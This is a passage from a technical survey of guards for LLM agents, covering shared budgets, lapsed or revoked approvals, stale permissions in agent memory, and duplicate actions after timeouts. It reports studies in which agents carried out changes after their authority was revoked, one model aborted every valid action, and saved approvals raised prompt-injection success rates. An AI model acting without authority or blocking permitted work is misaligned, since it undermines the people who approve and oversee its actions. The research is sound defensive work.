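| Software that refused the 21st run | 0 of 5 |

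The teams that had only the limit used about three times as many runs as they were allowed. Collisions between simultaneous checks would rarely cause such a large excess, so the main problem was probably that nothing enforced the limit. Showing agents the live count made little difference, although showing them the current value had corrected most of the clinic bookings in Kadu and colleagues' experiment. A clinic booking depends on one agent using the right fact, whereas a joint limit requires an agent to stop even when it has a good reason to run one more command. Each condition was tested only five times, which is a small sample, but teams never exceeded the enforced limit, and average progress on the task didn't fall.

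Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. Khan selected the reports from public issue pages because they described overruns, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is. Many of the overruns had causes other than a shared budget, such as an agent that kept retrying a failed call. In 11 entries in the wider catalogue, an agent handed work to several others that drew on the same budget at once. When Khan reproduced this race condition, unprotected code exceeded the limit in all 30 trials, while three protected versions, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never exceeded it.

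One of those versions makes the mistake hard to write by using a feature of the programming language Rust that stops a program from copying a value. An agent that delegates work must split its budget and hand over a part, and code that gives the same budget to two agents doesn't compile. A correctly locked counter is just as safe at runtime, but a programmer can forget the lock.

### Repairing conflicts afterwards

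Locks and rechecks both have a cost when agents work for minutes at a time. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, let agents run at the same time and ask them to repair any conflicts. Their system works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, the system puts them in a fixed order, such as agent 1 and then agent 2.
2. Each agent reads and writes without waiting. Its reads include the changes made so far by earlier agents and leave out those made by later ones.
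3. If agent 1 changes something that agent 2 has already read, the system notifies agent 2. Agent 2's model judges whether its plan still works and repairs only the affected steps.
4. If two writes arrive in the wrong order, the system undoes the later agent's write, using an undo step that each tool must supply in advance, and then applies both in the right order.
5. An action that nobody can undo, such as a payment or an email, waits until all earlier agents have finished.

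Lyu, Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this on a Kubernetes cluster where a faulty update has left several services running a bad version. Agent A lists the affected services and starts to repair them. Agent B has to create a trial copy of one service that matches its current version. B reads the bad version before A repairs that service, and uses it for the copy. A never repairs the copy, because it didn't exist when A made its list. Both agents report success, but the copy still has the bad version. As with the two transfers, the agents changed different things.

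With CoAgent, B was notified when A repaired the service and corrected the copy's version with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's change. Redoing B's work took about 29 seconds under an optimistic method that restarts an agent after a conflict.

The researchers built ten pairs of tasks that were bound to conflict and ran each pair ten times under each method:

| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Result |
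|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 times | correct in 13% of trials |
| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic, with restarts | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial, 1.83 times the token cost |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | about 5% less often correct than one at a time |

CoAgent's guarantee depends on the notified model judging correctly which parts of its plan have failed. In 5 of the 100 trials, the model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, misjudged whether a change mattered. It is an inexpensive model, and a stronger one might do better. But the safety mechanism would still depend on the model's judgement, which a guard is meant to avoid. In the budget example, agent 2's transfer would wait for agent 1 to finish, and agent 2 would receive notice that spending had reached 10, but only its own judgement would then stop it from making the transfer.

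### Choosing when to lock

*ATCC* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves the database's own locking instead. It treats everything an agent does in the database for one task as a single transaction. In its flight-booking example, such a transaction lasted about 20 seconds, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for an ordinary one. Restarting it could waste up to 100,000 tokens of the model's work.

Agents tend to read widely at first, then narrow their choices, and write only near the end. ATCC therefore starts each transaction without locks. As the agent does more work and gets closer to writing, a learned policy decides whether to lock the records that other transactions use most. When two transactions need the same lock, ATCC generally gives priority to the one that would take more work to redo. Other programs can still read the old value until the agent commits.

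In a test where a live model booked flights, ATCC completed about twice as many agent transactions as a standard locking method and 2.5 times as many as a standard optimistic method, and used about 60% fewer tokens than the optimistic method. Zhou and colleagues report gains of up to four orders of magnitude in simulated workloads, but some competing methods completed almost no agent transactions there, which makes any ratio to them very large.

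ATCC would prevent the overspend if both agents read and updated the team's total in their transactions, because one transaction would have to wait or restart. But it protects only data in one database and has no separate statement of the rule. He and Yu similarly distinguish ATCC, which learns when to switch methods, from their work, which defines what a commit must check.

CoAgent and ATCC both aim for a result that the agents could have produced by running one at a time. An agent that never checks the team's budget would overspend even when running alone, so neither system would stop it. MasuGate would stop it, because its policy reads the total before every transfer, whether or not the agent has read it.

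## Approvals that lapse or do not fit the action

An agent can stay within every shared limit and still act without permission, because permission can also change. A manager may revoke an approval, or the approval may expire or cover a different action. In each case the record the agent is about to write to can stay the same, so a guard that only compares version tokens does not detect the problem.

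In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent prepares a software release, but the owner revokes the only approval before publication. The software and the destination haven't changed, so the version check passes and the release goes out. An approval can also fail to cover the action from the start. An approval for ticket 42 doesn't authorize a change to ticket 99, even if the approval is still live and neither ticket has changed.

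Permission can lapse even when nobody revokes it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose authority rests on evidence about how it performs under certain market conditions. Suppose the system approves an order under authority version 41, and the order waits in a queue. The market then changes so much that the evidence no longer applies, so the system cuts the agent's trading limit and moves to version 42, although nobody has edited a policy. A queue worker that relies on the earlier approval will submit the order, while one that compares authority versions will reject it.

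### Zanzibar and the "new enemy"

Google faced the problem of stale permissions well before AI agents. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe the system that stores permissions for Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. Zanzibar keeps copies of its data in more than 30 locations, and a lagging copy can cause what they call the "new enemy" problem:

1. Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document.
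2. Alice asks Charlie to add new text to it.
3. Bob opens the document. If the check uses a copy of the list from before step 1, Bob can read the new text.

Reading the latest list every time would prevent this, but it would need slow requests between distant data centres. Zanzibar instead uses a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie:

1. When Charlie saves the new text, the application asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document. Zanzibar checks the latest list and returns a token that encodes the time of that check.
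2. The application stores the token together with the new text, in one atomic write.
3. When Bob opens the document, the application sends the token, and Zanzibar has to use a list at least as recent as the token.

Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved the text, so any list recent enough for the token includes the removal. This requires database timestamps that follow the order of cause and effect. A nearby copy can usually answer requests with tokens more than 10 seconds old, which are about 100 times as common as requests with newer tokens.

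The token guarantees that the permissions are at least as recent as the content, but not that they are current. Suppose an order last changed on Monday, and a manager revoked the agent's authority to refund it a second ago. A check that used Monday's token could read the permissions from just before the revocation and allow the refund. For changes to content, Zanzibar therefore checks the latest permissions without accepting a token. But Pang and colleagues don't require that check to be in the same transaction as the write, so it can miss a revocation made after the check and before the write.

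### One complete justification

Under commit-time authorization, Santos-Grueiro's proposal for checking permission as part of the write, an action may commit only if it has at least one complete justification, which has up to five parts:

| Part | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact action. | Approval 3 lets the agent change the status of ticket 42. |
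| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold. | The ticket is still at version 7, as it was when the manager approved the change. |
| Dependencies | The required earlier steps are complete. | The approval is final. |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action. | The ticket, the operation and the new status are the same. |
| Eligible path | The action may still come by this route. | Nobody has cancelled the branch of work that proposed it. |

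Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and can leave out the other parts if the action doesn't need them.

These facts often belong to different systems. The approval service knows which approvals are live, and the ticket service knows the current version. A guard can therefore collect answers that are all correct but don't belong together:

1. A manager gives approval 3 for the ticket at version 7.
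2. Someone edits the ticket, which moves to version 8.
3. The manager gives approval 4 for version 8, and later revokes it.
4. Nobody revokes approval 3, so it is still live.

| Question | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | Answers taken from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the approval live? | yes | no | yes, from approval 3 |
| Does it match the current version, 8? | no | yes | yes, from approval 4 |
| Does it justify the change? | no | no | appears to |

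A guard that checks each question separately gets two accurate, current answers and allows the change. But the manager revoked the only approval anyone gave for version 8, possibly because of the edit in step 2.

The mistake is to swap "some" and "every":

```
required:   ∃J ∀s   J satisfies s
too weak:   ∀s ∃J   J satisfies s
```

Here J is a justification and s is one of the parts the policy requires. The first line requires a single justification that satisfies every part. The second is true even if a different justification satisfies each part, as in the ticket example. An approval is a person's decision about one action in one situation, so a check that combines parts of different approvals can accept an action that nobody approved.

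To prevent this, each system signs its answer together with an identifier for the justification it belongs to, and the guard rejects answers whose identifiers differ. Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that, with this check, every justification the guard accepts includes a live approval given at the record's current version. The proof assumes that the policy requires the version, that the systems report honestly and that no two justifications share an identifier. A simpler remedy is to write the record's version into the approval.

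The agent may still act after losing one approval if it has another complete one. For example, if a second manager separately approves the change at version 8, the guard should allow it.

Santos-Grueiro found mixed approvals only in test cases built to produce them, so nobody knows whether deployed systems make this mistake. In one of those tests, the guard accepted the mixed approval after the identifier check was removed.

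### Approvals held by another service

A target system that holds both the approval and the record can repeat the whole check while it has the record locked. When another service holds the approvals, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, CommitGate, has that service issue a single-use grant for one exact action on one version of the record, with an expiry time. The target system uses up the grant as part of the write.

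Santos-Grueiro compared this with simpler checks on separate approval and ticket services. The ticket stayed at version 7 throughout, and only the approval changed. Each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs:

| Change to the approval | Version check on the ticket | Reread both services, then write | Single-use grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked before the final check | unsafe write | blocked | blocked |
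| Revoked after the check | unsafe write | unsafe write | blocked |
| Replaced by another valid approval | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The manager always revoked the approval before the service issued the single-use grant. If the manager revokes the approval afterwards, the grant can still be used until it expires. The delay between issue and use is at most τ + 2ε, where τ is the grant's lifetime and ε is the largest error in either system's clock. Stopping an action immediately would require a grant that the approval service can cancel, or a commit coordinated between the two services.

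Giving each grant a short lifetime limits this risk, but the grant may then expire before the agent can use it. In a test on cloud servers, 16 workers tried to change different records at once. With a lifetime of 0.1 seconds, about 96% of the actions completed in time, and with 0.3 seconds, almost all did. When the workers all tried to change the same record, only one in 16 succeeded, regardless of the lifetime, because the first write changed the record's version and made the other 15 grants useless.

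CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check and less than 1 millisecond on average to the whole process, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. These increases are relative to a simpler program that used the same single-use grants, so they don't include the time the grants add.

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) shows why a single-use grant must cover both the action and the facts behind it. The test included 4,403 actions that had become invalid after approval. Grants tied only to the action let through 60.5% of them, and grants tied only to the facts let through 39.0%. Grants tied to both let through none and still allowed all 5,899 valid actions.

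Shu's design, however, let through 25% of a suite of 2,560 attacks that other researchers had written, because some attacks broke rules that the grant didn't cover. The suite's own system, CONTINUITY, stopped every attack. Shu's reconstruction of commit-time authorization let through 44.5%, although Santos-Grueiro objects that it used a different policy and target. Santos-Grueiro also found that CONTINUITY accepted an approval for version 7 after the ticket had moved to version 8. But CONTINUITY does stop an action if the manager revokes the approval after the service has issued a permit, whereas CommitGate doesn't.

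### Failures in products and toolkits

Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running the approved command with different arguments, although nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In the other five, the approval outlived a fact it relied on, such as the contents of an approved script. A guard that only reread the state before acting would have missed the 12 mismatches. To find them, it would have had to compare the request with the approval. Thirteen of the advisories concern one product, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

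The agent toolkits LangChain and OpenHands run an approved call without rereading the approval or any outside state. In one LangChain test, a ticket's owner changed a relevant fact while the agent's write waited for approval. With no extra protection, all 28 writes went ahead without valid authority, and CommitGate blocked all 28 in matching runs. The models had no turn between the change and the write, so a more careful model couldn't have prevented the failure.

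CommitGate also blocked some harmless writes in the LangChain tests, as a version guard would, because its policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket.

In the OpenHands tests, agents fixed old bugs in a software library and published the result. After the agent had read the approval for the production site, the release owner silently revoked it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 12 attempts in total to publish there. A service that checked only the code repository accepted all 12, and one that also checked the approval accepted none. After the refusals, the agents published to a separately approved test site in 11 of 12 runs, as instructed, and the agent stopped in the remaining run. Two smaller models rarely got as far as publishing.

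Ordinary measures of task success can hide these failures. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and revoked the agent's authority just before its first change. Four of the models completed every task anyway, and the benchmark gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

### Whether agents react to a lost approval

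In a larger study, five models worked through 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a condition. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent completed the task without authority:

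| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider refused some requests. When given no signal, agents could have discovered 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary reading tools, but every model still completed more than half of the tasks it attempted that involved these changes. No tool could reveal the other 22 changes, so completing those tasks was always unauthorised.

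The status tool helped only if the agent used it. After the change, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. Agents in Kadu and colleagues' clinic test also rarely checked on their own. A notice can still come too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model sent the write before the notice could arrive.

A warning can also cause false blocks. In a separate test, the models received a validation result and could only commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of 215 actions flagged as invalid. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only four of the flagged actions, but it also aborted all 54 valid actions. Its outputs gave the need to check again as the reason, which the test didn't allow.

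### Consent that outlives the task

Many coding agents save a user's approvals so they don't have to ask again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight such agents in *When Consent Outlives Context* and found that four save approvals as rules that can allow later actions. They then measured, after a number of ordinary tasks, what share of the actions that normally need approval ran without a prompt.

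The share of later actions an agent allowed depended heavily on what its saved approvals matched. An agent that matched only the tool's name stopped asking after one task. One that matched the main command allowed 12% of later actions after one task and 84% after 64. Two agents with narrower rules allowed 11% and 12% after 64 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested what this means for an attacker with 508 prompt-injection cases and six models. They split the attacker's chance of success into three factors:

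```
P(success) = P(model attempts the action)
           × P(saved approval allows it, if attempted)
           × P(attack works, if allowed)
```

With no saved approvals, the second factor was zero. After 64 tasks with approvals saved by tool name, it was close to one, and attacks on four of the models succeeded 11.4% to 35.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most affected, with factors of 0.476, 0.995 and 0.741, which multiply to 0.351. Attacks on Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded because those models rarely attempted the harmful action.

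Matching the exact resource cut the success rate for the four affected models to between 1.2% and 3.9%. Approvals limited to the current task cut it to zero, but the user then has to approve the same action again in every new task.

A command can match a saved approval exactly but do something different because the files or programs it uses have changed, much like /tmp/X in Bishop and Dilger's example. In live tests of such cases on three coding agents, saved approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. To prevent this, a saved approval has to record the contents that made the action acceptable, and the guard has to check them again.

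### Permissions in an agent's memory

Long-running agents also keep notes on what they are allowed to do. Few researchers have studied this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that authority appeared in only 72 of 435 works.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five systems that store such notes. They loaded each with a revoked policy that permitted a harmful action and a current policy that forbade it, and asked an ordinary question. Two systems returned both policies every time and ranked the revoked one first. One did so by default, and the other only with its filter for expired records turned off. Agents that read the results took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

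| Defence | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Check of the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Filter that removes revoked records before the agent reads them | 0% |

The instruction had little effect because the agent saw only the text of the two policies, with nothing to show which was outdated. The filter works only if the memory system has marked the record as revoked and lets the application see the mark. When the researchers supplied the new policy as plain text, three of the five systems never recorded that it replaced the old one.

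Shen and colleagues also built a guard that looks for contradictions between unmarked records and withholds the older one. An early version estimated a record's age from its place in the search results. With one system, it withheld the current policy, kept the revoked one, and raised the rate of harmful actions from 0% to 100%. When the final version can't determine which record is older, it keeps both and reports a conflict.

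An agent can also give itself permission by mistake when it summarises its history. In an example from *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026), a buyer may spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from one supplier, until an amendment limits this to lunches. An accounting record then lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The agent copies that category into its notes as if it were a permission, and later orders $6,000 of refreshments.

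They had seven models write such notes and two others act on them, in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance tasks with no attacker:

| How the model kept structured notes | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote them once, from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Updated them after each new batch of events | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Updated them, and rebuilt them from the full history every three batches | 4.3% | 96.0% |

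Once the notes contained a false permission, the acting model used it in 99.0% of trials. Rebuilding the notes helped only until the next mistake. In one purchasing test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading records, and 48.1% when two more updates followed the rebuild. Cerruti and colleagues chose acting models that made no errors with correct notes, so the errors came from the notes. A guard that reads permissions from the system that issues them avoids this problem.

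### How long a revocation takes

Even in the issuing system, a revocation doesn't stop every action at once. *VERA* (2026) gives a simple estimate of how many operations can still go ahead on old authority:

```
operations = rate × (token lifetime + propagation delay)
```

Suppose an agent issues two refunds a minute, its login token lasts 10 minutes, and a revocation takes 30 seconds to reach other systems. The estimate is then 2 × 10.5, or 21 refunds. Shorter token lifetimes reduce the number. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a related method, in which an agent's credentials last only while its parent agent keeps proving that it is still running.

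The effect of revoking a permission is harder to work out when agents pass permissions to one another. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two companies in which agents 1 and 2 may both export data. In the first, the company authorised agent 1, which authorised agent 2. In the second, the company also authorised agent 2 directly. If the company revokes agent 1's permission, agent 2 loses its permission in the first case but keeps it in the second. A guard that stores only who has access today can't distinguish the two cases, so it must also record who granted what to whom.

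With N agents, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different sets of grants can give everyone the same access now but lead to different decisions later. For 10 agents, that is about 35 trillion sets. Choi and colleagues also gave four models 16 pairs of cases with opposite correct answers. Given a short extract of the history, no model got both answers right in more than two pairs. When a trusted system also supplied the current decision, each model got both right in 15 or 16 pairs.

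Work already under way is the hardest to stop. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list signals that an operator could mistake for proof that an agent has stopped:

| Signal | What may still happen |
|---|---|
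| The system acknowledges a request to cancel. | Subtasks and prepared actions may still commit. |
| The agent's process ends. | Queued jobs and remote tasks may continue. |
| The issuer revokes the agent's token. | Other credentials derived from it, and work already accepted, may remain valid. |

Their method first retires the old authority, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each system that can make a change then installs a fence, a rule that rejects any later action under that authority. The systems also account for every message in transit between them, much as Chandy and Lamport's snapshots do. If any system can't confirm its state, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success. A worker shared with another task can continue if it has separate, valid authority.

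Zhu and Wang tested this with scripted runs that used no outside services. In the three runs that only cancelled the task or retired the authority, an action scheduled earlier still went through. In both runs with fences, the target rejected the late action. It also did so after a restart and when an outdated process tried to act.

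## When the result of an earlier action is unknown

A guard may also be missing a fact about the agent's own last action. Suppose the agent asks the payment provider to refund 80 GBP and the call times out with no reply. The agent will probably propose the same refund again, and the guard then has to decide whether "nobody has refunded this order yet" still holds. The timeout fits four situations:

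| What happened to the first request | What the payment records show now | Total paid if the agent sends a second |
|---|---|---|
| It never arrived, or the provider failed to carry it out. | no refund | 80 GBP |
| It is still in a queue and will arrive later. | no refund | 160 GBP |
| The provider paid, but the copy that answers queries lags behind. | no refund | 160 GBP |
| The provider paid, and the reply got lost. | a refund | 160 GBP |

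A read resolves the uncertainty only in the last case. In the other three, it returns the same "no refund", and a second request is safe in only one of them. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) point out in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* that agent frameworks usually assume the reply to a tool call matches what happened. "Non-atomic" in their title refers to calls where the reply doesn't match.

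### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but paying out 80 GBP isn't. An idempotency key lets a client repeat a payment request safely:

1. The client creates a unique key and sends it with the refund request.
2. The provider pays the refund and saves its reply under that key.
3. The reply gets lost on the way back.
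4. The client sends the same request with the same key. The provider finds the key and returns the saved reply without paying again.

This works in all four situations in the table, as long as the provider supports keys and still has this one stored. The payments company Adyen tells clients they can safely retry this way after a timeout. But according to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its payments API may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and then treats a request with the same key as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* says that its billing service recognises a repeat for only 30 minutes. If a retry waits for a manager's approval until after the key expires, the customer may get paid twice.

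Version 1 of Stripe's interface saves replies even when they are server errors, so retrying with the same key returns the same error and doesn't finish the work. Version 2 instead tries to complete failed or partly failed work when the client retries.

The request must also stay the same. Stripe returns an error if a retry uses the old key with different parameters. If a model rewrites the refund request and adds a note, the provider may reject it, or the software may give it a new key and issue the refund twice. It is safer for the software to store the original request and resend it.

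A larger weakness is that a key identifies a request, while the guard's condition concerns an effect. Mansoor and colleagues compute their key as follows:

```
k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)
```

If a colleague or a second agent refunds the same order, `agent_id` differs, so the key does too, and the provider pays both refunds. Even the same agent gets a new key if it recomputes the key in the next time period. A shop could have everyone derive the key from the order number alone, but then a legitimate refund for a second item in the order would have the same key as the first refund. Stripe returns an error if the amounts differ. If both items cost 80 GBP and the requests are otherwise identical, the provider treats the second request as a repeat and returns the old reply, so the agent reports a payment that never happened. Even with keys, the write itself therefore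 still needs to check whether someone has already refunded the order.

### Looking up the result before retrying

Some services don't accept keys. The client can then query the target system after a timeout and retry only if the effect is absent. Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper around tool calls that does this, and that also sends a key where the service supports one. After an unclear reply, it waits briefly and checks whether the intended result exists:

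- If the result exists, the wrapper reports success.
- If the result is absent, the wrapper sends the request again with the same key.
- If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks again, up to a limit.

The target system must support a query that reveals the action's effect, and a developer must write the check for each task. The check fails in the second and third rows of the table above, where the records show no refund although one has happened or soon will.

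Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulator on two tasks. In one, the agent creates a customer record, activates it and sends exactly one welcome message. In the other, it records an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed visibility, partial writes and conflicts at three levels. At the highest, 35% of calls could time out after the request had gone out. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite ran each combination 25 times, for 300 runs in total:

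| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates, plain retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper | Task success, plain retry | Task success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

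Four of the six reductions in duplicates are statistically significant. The comparison is biased toward the wrapper, though, because the plain-retry agent was instructed to repeat failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The success scores also don't reflect some of the harm. At the highest fault level, a fifth of the wrapper's runs contained a duplicate, yet every run counted as a success.

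A separate test on the customer task suggests that most of the benefit came from checking. An agent that checked and never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and created duplicates in 20%. Checking and then retrying gave 72% success and 28% duplicates, and retrying without checking gave 58% and 42%. The gap between the first two is small, but the test shows no sign that retrying helped, and each retry could create a duplicate.

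### A record written before the call

Keys and lookups both fail if the software crashes and loses its record of what it sent. After a restart, it can't tell that there is a refund to look up, and if it retries with a new key, the provider will treat that as a new request. The software should therefore save the exact request and its key to durable storage before sending it, and mark the entry complete when the reply arrives. The store of entries waiting to be sent is called an outbox.

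Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tested such a record by killing their prototype at four points, 50 times each:

| Moment of the crash | Duplicate effects | Effects that never happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before it wrote the record | 0 | 50 |
| After the record, before the effect | 0 | 50 |
| After the effect, before it marked the entry complete | 0 | 0 |
| After it marked the entry complete | 0 | 0 |

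Crashes in the second and third rows leave the same entry, a request without a result. These were unit tests of a single program with a local database. With an outside payment provider, the software would still need a key or a lookup to find out which of the two crashes had happened, though the entry would identify the request to check.

### When "no reply" may count as "no effect"

Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, combine all three remedies in a guard. Their rule is that "response absence is not interpreted as no effect". For the refund, it works like this:

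1. Before sending, AID-Guard checks the exact request and the provider's current state. It sets aside one use of the user's approval and saves the request and the attempt.
2. If no reply comes, that use stays reserved, and nobody can issue a replacement request.
3. AID-Guard asks the provider for the final result, or resends the identical request under the same key. If the refund went through, it records this and closes the case.
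4. If the provider shows no refund, the first request may still be on its way. The provider therefore has to cancel it for good, so that it rejects the request if it arrives late. Tong and colleagues call this protection a delivery fence.
5. Only then does AID-Guard release the approval or pass it to a single replacement request.

The same rule applies after a crash, because the database holds everything needed to continue. AID-Guard may look up the result or resend the identical request after restarting, but it can't create a new request just because it lost the reply.

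Steps 4 and 5 need a lot from the provider:

- a stable identifier for the first request, tied to its exact contents;
- a way to cancel that request, so that either the payment or the cancellation wins and never both;
- a query that reliably distinguishes a completed payment from a cancelled one;
- a promise to remember the cancellation for as long as recovery might take.

Stopping client retries isn't enough, because the client may already have sent the request. If the provider lacks these features, the refund stays unresolved and the approval stays in use until someone finds out the result another way. That can block a valid refund for a long time.

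Tong and colleagues tested recovery in Stripe's test mode. In 30 trials, they cancelled a pending payment, confirmed that Stripe rejected a later attempt to complete it, and then made one replacement payment. In ten more trials, AID-Guard crashed after Stripe had cancelled the payment but before recording the cancellation. On restart, it blocked a replacement until a lookup had confirmed the cancellation. No trial produced a duplicate payment. They also sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same moment 30 times, but the cancellation took effect first every time, so they did not test what happens when the payment goes through just before the cancellation arrives.

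The provider supplied much of the protection. In a separate test without AID-Guard's own recovery fence, the provider's keys and cancelled states still prevented any extra payments.

The prototype is slow. A normal action took a median of 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 without the guard. Recovery took 10.0 seconds on average after a lost reply and 14.5 when AID-Guard had to establish that nothing had happened. AID-Guard's strictest approvals, which fixed every argument in advance, cut the number of legitimate tasks completed from 41 of 48 to 20 with one model and from 42 to 25 with another.

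### Undoing what went through

An agent may be able to reverse the part of a task that has already taken effect. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed this for long database transactions, which delay shorter ones by holding on to the data they use. A saga divides the long transaction into a sequence of short ones. Either they all complete, or compensating transactions run to make up for the ones that completed. Under this approach, an agent that has booked a hotel and then a car but can't get a flight would cancel the car and then the hotel.

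Every step needs a compensating action in the target system, and that action may cost money or fail. Other people can also act on the result of a step before the saga reverses it. For example, a customer may spend the 80 GBP before the shop tries to take it back. Some steps cannot be reversed at all, since a later message cannot undo the sending of an email.

Compensation is also risky when the result is unknown. If the timed-out refund never happened, charging the customer 80 GBP to "reverse" it takes money the customer is owed. A cancellation that refers to the original request avoids this, because it does nothing if there is no refund to cancel. But the cancellation may arrive before a delayed refund request, which will then go through unless the provider blocks late requests.

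### Holding effects back

Two systems from 2026 avoid some of these repairs by delaying effects until the whole task is ready. In Atomix, a developer labels each tool's effects, and the label determines when they happen:

| Type of effect | Example | When it happens | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | a hotel booking | at once | Atomix cancels the booking. |
| Bufferable | a change to a local file | when the task commits | Atomix discards the change. |
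| Irreversible | a confirmation email | when the task commits | Atomix never sends the email. |

The agent receives a notice that the email is in the queue and carries on. Before committing, Atomix waits until earlier work on the same resources has finished. Each transaction T has a position e(T) in a fixed order, and each resource r has a marker called a frontier, which shows how far along that order all earlier work on r is complete. T may commit only when

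```
frontier(r) ≥ e(T)    for every resource r that T read or changed
```

If an earlier transaction changed something T had read, Atomix cancels T and tries again from the new state.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared this with simplified versions of other methods. In one test, GPT-4.1 worked on 30 customer-service tasks while 10% of tool calls took effect but returned an error, as when a refund goes through but the reply is lost. In another, a task requested an email and then failed, so the email should never have been sent.

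| Method | Tasks completed cleanly with lost replies | Unwanted emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30% | 500 |
| Compensation, as in a saga | 43% | 400 |
| Restore a saved state and replay | 57% | 200 |
| Atomix | 63% | 0 |

Atomix and replay differed by only two tasks out of 30 in the first test. The email result is clearer, but two other methods that held emails until the task was certain also sent none, so the benefit there comes from holding the email, whichever software does it.

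Atomix also depends on correct labels. When the researchers labelled the email as something other than irreversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. Nor does Atomix judge whether an action is allowed. In one test it committed all 22 invalid actions, and it committed none once the researchers added a check before the commit. A guard could do that check, but it would need to read the facts again just before the commit, because holding an effect lengthens the gap between check and use.

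*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back the effects of a whole task and examines them together. The agent's file changes go into a separate copy of its workspace, and messages and other outside actions go into an outbox. Cordon also records which results each effect came from, so it can detect that a harmless-looking Slack message summarises a log containing a secret key, which a check of the message alone might miss.

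Chen and colleagues wrote 45 workflows with risks of this kind. An unprotected agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. Since the workflows targeted the risks Cordon looks for, these results are weak evidence of how it handles other failures. Cordon hardly changed the success rate on two standard benchmarks of ordinary tasks. It undid local changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 trials. When the researchers instead restored the files with Git, a common version-control tool, the agent could resume in none of the trials after an ordinary restore and in 12 after a more thorough clean-up.

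Holding a refund back only postpones the original problem, because Cordon still has to send the request in the end and the reply can still get lost. Its rules after a crash depend on how far the task had got:

- If nothing had run, Cordon cancels the task.
- If some commands may have run, a person has to review it.
- If Cordon was checking the task, it checks again.
- If it had approved the task, it compares the files with a list saved before the commit, and then finishes the commit or rolls it back.

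Cordon doesn't resend an outside action that has already left the outbox unless there is evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Without that evidence, the case goes to audit or compensation. The published results measure how well Cordon restores local files but don't include a test of this rule with a real outside service.

### When only part of an action succeeds

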